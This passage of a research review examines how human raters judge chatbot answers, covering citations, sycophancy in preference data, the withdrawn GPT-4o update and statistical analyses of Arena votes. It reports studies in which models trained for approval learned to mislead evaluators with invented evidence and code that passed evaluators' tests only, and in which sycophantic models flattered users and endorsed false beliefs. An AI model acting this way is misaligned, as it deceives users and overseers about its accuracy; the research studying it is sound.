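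Participants could see where a citation led by moving the mouse over its number, but they did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Checking may have removed the undeserved trust, but participants chose when to check and may have checked the answers they already doubted.

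*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that sources can help. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources.

Explanations made people more likely to adopt Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and they reduced reliance on wrong ones. The sources came from real AI search tools, so a reader who opened one could find information that contradicted Theta, which would not be possible with an invented link. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, although only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers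 contradicted themselves.

These experiments measured trust or reliance, and an annotator comparing two answers may behave differently. If only one answer has references, the annotator may give them more weight or be more inclined to open them. A fair test would use pairs of answers with the same text but different references (valid, invented or none), and record which answer the annotator chose and whether they opened the references.

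### Would better annotators solve the problem?

Experts did better than crowd-workers in Wu and Aji's study, so developers might argue that these results reflect hurried, untrained crowd-workers and that experts or fact-checking tools would remove the effect. But the experts also spent about two minutes on each comparison, while the crowd-workers were required to spend only 20 seconds, so extra time may explain part of the difference.

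Presentation can still influence annotators who know the subject. The practising lawyers in the study by Yang, Chen and colleagues usually preferred the excellent legal answers, but no longer did so after a model had lengthened the weaker ones. Even if some of the added material was useful, that reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts judge substance alone.

Instructions and payment don't seem to be enough to make people catch errors either. Hosking and colleagues told the crowd-workers who marked errors to look facts up, but they still missed most of the errors in ordinary responses. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People corrected fewer errors when a correction meant extra work, and those sceptical of AI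 caught more errors than those favourable towards it. The participants read tables rather than judging chatbot answers, but the results suggest that the choice of annotators can matter more than their pay.

Practice may help more. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had crowd-workers check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini. In the first round, individual workers were right 75.1% of the time. In a later round, when the same pool had more experience, accuracy rose to 82.7%. The researchers did not assign people to practise, so some of the gain could have come from weaker workers dropping out. Taking the majority verdict of several workers raised first-round accuracy to 80.6%.

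The same researchers tested ten ways of doing the task, nine of them with an AI fact-checking assistant. They focused on 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was low. Showing workers search results and quotations from web pages, without the assistant's verdict, raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy rose when the hidden verdict was right and did not detectably fall when it was wrong.

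Adding the assistant's verdict and reasoning made workers more accurate when the verdict was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. A verdict with a confidence score also led workers to accept the assistant's wrong verdicts. Once workers had more practice, the evidence alone no longer improved their accuracy, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it.

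A fact-checking tool can recreate the problem it is meant to solve, because annotators may accept its confident verdict without checking it. Jain and colleagues showed that people can become better at finding errors. They did not vary the tone of the sentences, so their results do not show whether these people would then find as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones. An annotator who finds every error could still prefer the firmer of two correct answers.

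## Agreement with the user and training for approval

Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on who is asking, unlike a firm tone, which sounds firm to every reader. If two neighbours describe the same quarrel to a chatbot, a reply that takes the first neighbour's side will please one and annoy the other. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Agreement alone is not sycophancy, because the user may be right. It also matters whether annotators wrote the prompt themselves. Arena voters did, but crowd-workers may be judging answers to somebody else's prompt, in which case their pride is not at stake.

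### Agreement in preference data

To find out what annotators reward, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a collection of crowd-workers' choices published by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a simple version of the earlier utility model,

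$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if response $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if response $B$ has more, and 0 if they are level, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. On comparisons held back from the fitting, the model predicted 71.3% of choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped a response win.

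The agreement feature is so broad that it includes responses that are not sycophantic, such as giving vegetarian recipes to someone who asked for them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated claims that deserved agreement from those that did not. They used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to classify each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types, and to rate how far each response agreed with it. They applied this method to HH-RLHF, Arena votes and Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries.

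The table shows how often the response people preferred was the more agreeable one. Each gap is the percentage of preferred responses that were more agreeable than the alternative, minus the percentage that were less agreeable.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
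| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

When the two responses differed in agreeableness, people picked the more agreeable one 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. The Arena votes fit this summary poorly, since the gap is larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. (The difference between those two gaps is uncertain, because some groups may contain little more than 100 comparisons. A gap based on 100 would have a standard error of about seven points.)

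One possible reason is that Arena voters had made the claims themselves, while the HH-RLHF crowd-workers were playing the part of a user. But the datasets differ in other ways, and a response that agrees with the user may also be clearer or more helpful than the other response, so these figures don't show that agreement caused people's choices.

### Agreeing with a false belief

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the user was wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the Sun looks yellow from space. For each one, a version of Claude wrote a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and a correction that explained the mistake. The researchers also included a correction without an explanation.

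The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a reply that agreed with the user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time, but the bare correction was also much less informative. When the correction included an explanation, the agreeing reply usually scored lower, though it still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which were those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

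Five crowd-workers then judged each pair, choosing between the agreeing reply and the explained correction without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the false beliefs themselves, so the experiment, like those on assertive errors, mostly tested whether people could detect a persuasive falsehood. It does not show how people react to being told that they are wrong.

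The agreeing replies were also unusually strong, because the researchers kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. A few of the hardest "misconceptions", such as the claim that the Weight Watchers programme is sensible, are partly matters of opinion, so choosing the agreeing reply in those cases is not clearly a mistake.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read either a supportive reply or one that agreed with the forum's users. In the third,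 800 people judged replies about themselves, after discussing a real conflict of their own with a supportive or critical chatbot for eight rounds.

The table gives the estimated effect of getting the supportive version. Participants answered on seven-point scales, except for trust, which they rated from 0 to 7.

| Outcome | First imagined quarrel experiment | Second imagined quarrel experiment | Live chat |
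|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Support raised people's opinion of the adviser moderately and their opinion of their own conduct much more. It also made them less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the quarrel: 50% did so, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

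Agreement mattered more than friendliness. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how highly participants rated the reply, how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. In the second experiment, some participants were told that a person had written the reply. They rated it more highly, but a supportive reply influenced their view of the quarrel about as much as it influenced participants who thought an AI system had written it.

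The experiments had no neutral condition because, the researchers explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, the supportive chatbot in the live chat had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical one had instructions to do the opposite. Neither had instructions to work out who was right, and some participants probably had behaved well, so part of the preference for the supportive chatbot could be a dislike of unfair criticism.

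Correctness is also hard to establish here. The imagined quarrels used a forum's verdict as a proxy for correctness, and the live chats had no independent verdict. Participants also rated one kind of reply instead of choosing between two.

### When people dislike flattery

Other studies suggest that people object to disagreement but don't always want more praise. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed everyday questions with one of four versions of an AI assistant: objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. They rated the objective version lowest for respect, at 3.66 on average, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. But the ordinary version's ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version. This suggests that developers may gain little by making ordinary assistants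 more sycophantic. It does not show that people are indifferent to flattery, because ordinary assistants already tend to agree with users.

Too much validation can lower trust. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had people judge replies to personal problems, with validation ranging from little to a great deal. As validation increased, trust and perceived competence first rose and then fell. Experiments with only two levels of validation, like those of Cheng and colleagues, can't detect such a peak.

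Whether people notice the flattery also matters. The 2026 study *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examined comments from people who had noticed it in ChatGPT. Some considered the chatbot's feedback meaningless because it would validate any position, and some lost motivation when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery. Others valued the support. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues' participants often described their chatbot as objective or honest, about equally often whether it was supportive or critical.

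This difference fits the earlier distinction between taste and inference. Users who believe a chatbot is impartial can take its agreement as evidence that they are right, and so trust it more. Its agreement is not evidence to users who know it agrees with everybody, so they have less reason to trust its advice, though they may still enjoy the support.

### Optimising for a reward model

If annotators sometimes reward agreement, training on their choices could make a chatbot more sycophantic, though not necessarily, because the same choices also reward truth. Sharma and colleagues tested this by generating up to 32 responses to a prompt and keeping the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. When there were more responses to choose from, the selected ones repeated users' mistakes less often. But some kinds of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude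 2. Some sycophancy was also present before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

In a harder test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic about the misconceptions, generated 4,096 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were still sycophantic. Selecting a truthful reply whenever one existed would have reduced this to about 25%. Truthful replies were usually available, but the reward model often scored a sycophantic one higher.

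Developers also train chatbots on the approval of judge models, and the judge's instructions can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony guide rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Versions of a small Llama model trained with guides that promoted 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for versions trained with guides that promoted the opposite values.

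That three-point difference is small, and the researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The result shows that a well-meant scoring guide can encourage sycophancy, not that most do.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

The clearest experiment on training for approval does not involve flattery at all. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured people's approval of a model's answers, and the answers' true correctness, before and after training. They used two tasks with known solutions:

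- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them.
- In the programming task, a model wrote code to solve a problem. Ten students with experience of the programming language Python had ten minutes to decide whether the code was correct, and they could run it on test cases of their own.

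For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with two reward models, one based on Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded a model of the same size for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because the students mostly checked code with a few simple tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness.

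| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, so a developer who looked only at approval would have overestimated the progress. When the reward was based on judgements of arguments, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to a change in which questions it failed.

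The answers had become harder to judge, and carelessness alone does not explain the evaluators' mistakes. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the evaluator's first one.

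Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models gave correct answers more often, and their wrong answers misled people much less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward was responsible, not reinforcement learning in general.

Training for approval can therefore lower $d$, the chance that an annotator notices an error. The size of the effect today is less clear, because the models were small, the evaluators worked under time limits, and nobody trained the models for both approval and correctness, as developers now often do.

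### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI combined several rewards when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in April 2025, but the chatbot still became so sycophantic that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

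The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from the same period, says that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

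The tests before the launch gave conflicting signals:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those required for a launch measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between responses and how much people use the chatbot.
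- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not identify sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the testers' doubts and released the update on 24 and 25 April. After watching how people used it for two days, the company decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to block a launch over such problems even when user trials look good.

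The case is the best-known example of approval ratings favouring a model that its own developer judged to be worse. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison that removes only the thumbs-up reward. The company also had an interest in how people understood the episode, though its account is not flattering.

### Sycophancy in current models

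Recent models do well on some older tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) applied three kinds of probe from Sharma and colleagues' test set to four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, using two prompting methods. It found no sycophantic responses in 22 of the 24 combinations. The paper treats this as a sign that the probes have become too easy.

Models still behave sycophantically in longer conversations. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 390 scenarios with simulated users who continued the conversation. The rate of sycophancy ranged from 26.2% of scenarios (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). A single-question test would have missed nearly all of these failures, because 94% came after the first reply.

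There is little sign that sycophancy declines steadily from one model generation to the next. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined first replies from 102 models from 17 companies and found that every model offered more supporting than opposing considerations on average, with no trend over time. That measure is crude, because some users' plans deserve more support than opposition. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

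Researchers usually test models through the programming interface that companies offer to software developers, but the public mostly uses websites and apps. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models the same interpersonal conflicts through both kinds of access. For one measure, they described each conflict once from each person's side and counted how often the model told both people that they were not at fault, which requires no outside judgement of who was right.

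ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often on its website than through the programming interface, while DeepSeek did it much less often on its website (43.0% against 82.3%). Across all the measures, three of the four chatbots were more sycophantic on their websites, so the usual tests may underestimate the sycophancy the public sees.

Information about the user can also increase sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, an older model. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the increase depended on details that matched the message.

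These tests measure what models do, not whether people prefer the sycophantic replies or whether training on human approval produced them. *FIGS* shows why removing sycophancy is difficult. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but also made their replies colder in 110 scenarios where some validation was appropriate. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate in those scenarios rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%.

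## Statistical analyses of human votes

Most experiments on appeal test a few features on prompts that the researchers chose. Public collections of votes are much larger and come from people who asked their own questions, so researchers can use them to estimate the weights of many features at once. But nobody controls how the responses differ, so an effect attributed to one feature may come from something else that tends to accompany it.

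### How regression assigns the weights

Researchers measure each feature in both responses and take the differences. They then find the weights that make the recorded votes most likely under the logistic utility model. A positive weight for length means the longer response tended to win when the other measured features were equal.

Suppose 100 voters each compare a long answer with a short one. Only the long answer is correct in 30 pairs, only the short one is correct in 10, and the two are equally good in the other 60. Voters choose the correct answer 80% of the time when only one is correct, and choose at random when the two are equally good. They don't care about length, but the long answer still gets 56 votes (24 + 2 + 30). A regression without a measure of correctness would attribute that advantage to length.

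A poor measure of correctness solves only part of the problem. If a judge model misses half of the errors, it will score 80 of the pairs as equally correct. The long answer will win 43 of those, or 54%, so length will still seem to matter.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a similar failure in robotics. A reward model was trained on comparisons of a simulated robot feeding someone. When the reward model had no information about the food, it gave more weight to irrelevant details such as the angle of a joint. A robot trained on its scores succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had complete information.

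Votes can also mislead when voters write their own prompts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who like jargon more than other people do and also receive more of it, because they ask about specialised topics. Their votes would therefore exaggerate how much the general public likes jargon.

Regression also cannot easily separate the effects of features that usually occur together. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Arena. When bold text was the only formatting feature in the regression, a response with one standard deviation more bold text had 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when they added headings, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% when they also added length and measures of the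 language. For two otherwise evenly matched responses, these odds correspond to win rates of about 56%, 54% and 53%. The regression did not include correctness, so even the 11% may partly reflect better answers.

All these analyses depend on researchers choosing the right features. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a neural network to find features that predict people's choices. This can reveal features that nobody thought to measure, but it doesn't show that they caused the choices.

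### How much accuracy counts on Arena

Fradkin and colleagues estimated their utility model on 115,396 Arena comparisons and tested its predictions on another 12,921. The utility model includes each response's accuracy, which a judge model, GLM 5.2, scored out of 10. It also includes a separate constant for each of 105 chatbots, to account for any general popularity that the measured features do not explain.

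The table shows how much utility an answer loses for a voter with average tastes when its accuracy score is below 10. The last column converts this loss into a win rate, assuming the two answers have the same style, come from the same chatbot and are not both rejected.

| Accuracy score | Loss of utility | Chance that an answer scored 10 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% |
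| 4 | 0.76 | 68% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% |

GLM 5.2 was instructed to give a 6 or 7 to an answer with a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 to one that was fundamentally wrong or made up. Voters almost always reject the worst answers, but they choose a perfect answer over one scored 7 only 57% of the time. Between a 7 and a 3, they choose the 7 in 73% of cases.

An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of the time, because the extra length adds 0.39 to its utility. If the longer answer has an accuracy score of 7 and the shorter one has a perfect score, the lower accuracy subtracts 0.29, which leaves the longer answer ahead by 0.10. It should therefore win between 52% and 53% of the time.

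Fradkin and colleagues measure length as the logarithm of the number of tokens. A tenth of the responses have fewer than about 81 tokens, and a tenth have more than about 1,700. If the logarithms are normally distributed, a response one standard deviation longer than another is roughly three times as long. Doubling the length would add about 0.23 to utility, which is not enough to make up for a fall in accuracy from 10 to 7. Some of the extra text may also be useful information.

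Most other features of style have little effect on average once length is held fixed. An answer with a table beats an otherwise identical one 54% of the time. One standard deviation more bold text adds only 0.06 to utility, and headings and lists add even less. In the French votes, by contrast, bold text had a slightly larger weight than length. This may be partly because the French analysis included a measure of vocabulary that automatically falls as a text gets longer, so some of the effect of length was attributed to that measure.

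Confident wording did not help on Arena either. Assertive phrasing lowered utility by 0.05, and tentative phrasing by 0.10. These figures are hard to compare with the experiments on confidence, in which people seemed to miss more errors when an answer sounded assertive. Fradkin and colleagues add the effects of tone and accuracy together, so their model can't show whether an assertive tone makes an inaccurate answer more acceptable.

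### Can a language model measure accuracy?

The estimates depend on the accuracy of GLM 5.2's scores. To check them, Fradkin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score both responses in 1,373 comparisons. When neither model gave the two responses equal scores, the models agreed about which was more accurate 84% of the time. They agreed less about middling responses. Of the responses that GLM 5.2 scored from 4 to 6, Claude scored only 46% in that range.

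Random scoring errors would make accuracy seem less important than it is, but a rough calculation suggests that the effect is small. If the two models make mistakes independently and equally often, agreement of 84% implies that each misjudges which response is more accurate about 9% of the time. The response with the higher accuracy score won 58% of the raw votes. Correcting for these mistakes raises that to about 60%, so they do not explain why accuracy decides so few votes.

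The calculation leaves out pairs that one of the models scored as equal. It also misses errors that both models make, which could be common because neither model worked from verified answers. If both models scored a false answer highly, a voter who knew the subject and rejected that answer would seem not to care about accuracy.

The score doesn't always measure truth. For creative or subjective prompts with nothing to check, GLM 5.2 scored whether the response was consistent and followed the instructions. Writing tasks made up 19% of the prompts that the researchers could classify.

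### Different prompts and different voters

How much accuracy matters also depends on the prompt. Fradkin and colleagues summarise each prompt with three scores, one of which is highest where the winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted. When that score is one standard deviation above average, inaccuracy reduces utility only 58% as much as usual, and length adds 0.55 to utility instead of 0.39. The longer answer scored 7 would then beat the shorter perfect one about 59% of the time.

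Voters differ even more. The main model implies that 16% of them give no weight to accuracy, while a voter at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% figure assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without this assumption, the model fits about equally well and implies that 10% of voters mildly prefer inaccurate answers.

A version with three groups of voters fits better than either of these. It gives 35% of voters a weight near zero, 48% about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% a weight 5.3 times the average. If the losses in the table apply, voters in the 17% group would choose a perfect answer over one scored 7 about 82% of the time, and those in the 48% group only 51% of the time. The average of 57% may therefore describe few voters.

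Tastes in style vary too. An estimated 42% of voters prefer an answer without a table, 46% dislike emoji and 9% prefer shorter answers. But the analysis treats every comparison as if it came from a different person, so the variation may reflect differences between people, changes in the same person's preferences from one occasion to another, or both.

Fradkin and colleagues used their estimates to simulate services that choose among answers from ten chatbots. They compared each service with one that always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular of the ten on average. A service that considered the prompt was predicted to win 54% of the time. One that also considered the user's tastes was predicted to win 65% of the time, although the chatbots it chose had a lower average benchmark score than Gemini (63 against 70).

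Telling Gemini which stylistic features the user liked was enough to produce a predicted win rate of 68%. Nearly all of the gain came from links, emoji, tables and length, and hardly any from accuracy. In the utility model, a link raises an answer's predicted utility even if the link doesn't work. Nobody voted on the new answers, so people might have liked them less than the model predicts. Still, the simulation shows how a developer who trusted such a model could raise the predicted win rate without making the answers more accurate.

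### What people say they want

Researchers can also compare what people say they value with what they reward. In late 2023, participants in PRISM, a public dataset, rated the importance of several qualities in a chatbot's answers from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90 and being factual and informative averaged 89. The participants then talked with chatbots. In each conversation, up to four of 21 chatbots answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

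In their lens-model study, Chen and colleagues compared seven of the stated priorities with 29,347 of these ratings. They compared only answers to the same prompt, so differences between generous and harsh raters could not affect the results. They also controlled for which chatbot wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating for one standard deviation more |
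|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 |

The survey had not asked about length, formatting or refusals. These three features, together with positive wording and praise for the user, explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven text measures that Chen and colleagues designed to match the stated priorities.

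The measure for "factual and informative" counted numbers and capitalised words, so an invented date would raise it as much as a real one. It was almost unrelated to how factual people found the answers. Length predicted that impression better, so people may have treated length as a sign of facts. The result therefore doesn't show that people claim to want facts but really want length.

The match between what people said and what they rewarded depended heavily on how Chen and colleagues measured each quality. They tried three approaches:

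- a single feature of the text, such as the density of numbers and names
- a combination of twelve features, weighted by how well they predicted people's impressions of the quality
- the average impression that other participants had of the chatbot that wrote the answer.

They then estimated how much more weight people gave to a quality for each standard deviation higher it ranked among their priorities. The average increase was 0.00 rating points when the quality was measured by the single features, 0.33 with the combinations and 0.85 with the other participants' impressions. Someone who said facts were especially important thus tended to favour chatbots that other people found factual, but not answers with more numbers and names.

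The match disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with impressions of a different quality, so a general liking for good chatbots does not fully explain this result. But the impressions also average many people's ratings, which makes them less noisy than a measure of one text. The difference between 0.33 and 0.85 could be due to chance, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from measuring perceptions and how much from averaging. An impression that a chatbot is factual may also be wrong.

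People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. How people ranked seven general priorities did not detectably predict this weight. Asking users "Do you want short answers?" may therefore be more useful than asking whether they value helpfulness.

People's tastes in length also differed in a stable way. After adjusting for how widely each person's ratings vary, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If those weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers. Fradkin and colleagues estimate the same share for Arena, which is reassuring because the two datasets involve different people and methods.

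The two analyses differ on how much it helps to know the user. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, 40 of a user's past choices gave 58% of the gain possible from knowing the user's tastes as well as the prompt. When Chen and colleagues predicted real ratings, personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved it by 1.11 points.

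This is partly because the people in PRISM had a median of only six conversations each. The simulation also assumes that tastes differ only between users and that each user's taste stays the same from one prompt to the next. In PRISM, the weights people gave to most features varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. If the same is true on Arena, the simulation overstates how much a service could learn from a user's past choices.

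### Errors, opinions and admitted limits

In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared human votes with the choices of 32 language models on 5,240 pairs of responses from an early collection of Arena votes. GPT-4 Turbo rated the responses on most of 29 properties, including friendliness, clarity and the number of minor, moderate and severe errors.

For each property, the researchers recorded only which response had more of it. They estimated each property's weight separately for different kinds of request, such as coding or advice, using a method that pulls uncertain weights towards zero. The table gives the average chance that a response with fewer errors wins when all the other properties are equal.

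| Type of error | Human voters | GPT-4 Turbo | Highest of the other 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% | 65.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced judge models are. However, the comparison favours GPT-4 Turbo, because the same model identified the errors. If it wrongly marked a true claim as false, it would probably also penalise the response when judging, whereas a well-informed voter would not. The researchers checked a sample of 188 errors found by GPT-4 Turbo and agreed with 160. The other 28 (15%) would make human voters appear less concerned about errors than they are.

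For eight of eleven kinds of request, having fewer severe errors was among the three properties human voters favoured most. The exceptions were advice, practical writing such as emails, and code. For code, voters most favoured novelty, rich information and length, possibly because many of them did not run the programs and so missed the errors.

When a prompt expressed a personal view or preference, people favoured support for it more than any other property of a response. Li and colleagues call this sycophancy, but their measure, like Sharma and colleagues' agreement feature, also covers following instructions. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a day in Paris without museums, and an itinerary that leaves them out counts as supporting the user's stance.

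More worryingly, when prompts contained mistakes or bias, people gave little weight to whether the response corrected them, while GPT-4 Turbo favoured correction more than any other property. There were only 401 such prompts, and voters may not have realised that their own prompt was mistaken.

People also disliked responses that admitted limits, such as saying that the chatbot cannot do something or acknowledging an earlier mistake, especially when the request was unsafe or the conversation was casual. Voters may dislike the admission itself or want the help they did not get. Similarly, Movva and colleagues report that Arena users tend to vote against refusals, and refusal language lowered ratings in PRISM. These findings do not show that people dislike useful answers that honestly state uncertainty.

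Li and colleagues tested whether their weights could predict the effect of changing a response. They instructed four chatbots to write answers with either the three properties that a judge favoured most for the given kind of request or the three it favoured least. For the human judgements, two of the researchers compared answers to 80 AlpacaEval prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's reference responses.

Adding the favoured properties raised the human win rates by 0 to 3.75 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance with 80 prompts. Adding the least favoured ones lowered the win rates by 2.5 to 20 points. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, by contrast, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate rose from 50% to 82% when its responses showed the favoured properties. The human weights were thus more useful for identifying what to avoid than for finding ways to please people, although the human judges were two researchers,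 who represent the public poorly.

### Why the estimates for accuracy differ

Fradkin and colleagues call accuracy the most valued attribute of a response, compared with features of style. Li and colleagues describe people as less sensitive to errors than judge models are. Both analyses find that people usually reject serious errors and care much less about small ones.

The two studies differ on how much minor errors matter. Fradkin and colleagues find a small but clear preference for an answer scored 10 over one scored 9, while Li and colleagues find no preference for fewer minor errors. Fradkin and colleagues have a larger Arena sample, which makes weaker effects easier to detect, and Li and colleagues use a method that pulls small weights towards zero. Li and colleagues' data also contained few minor errors, about one for every four responses.

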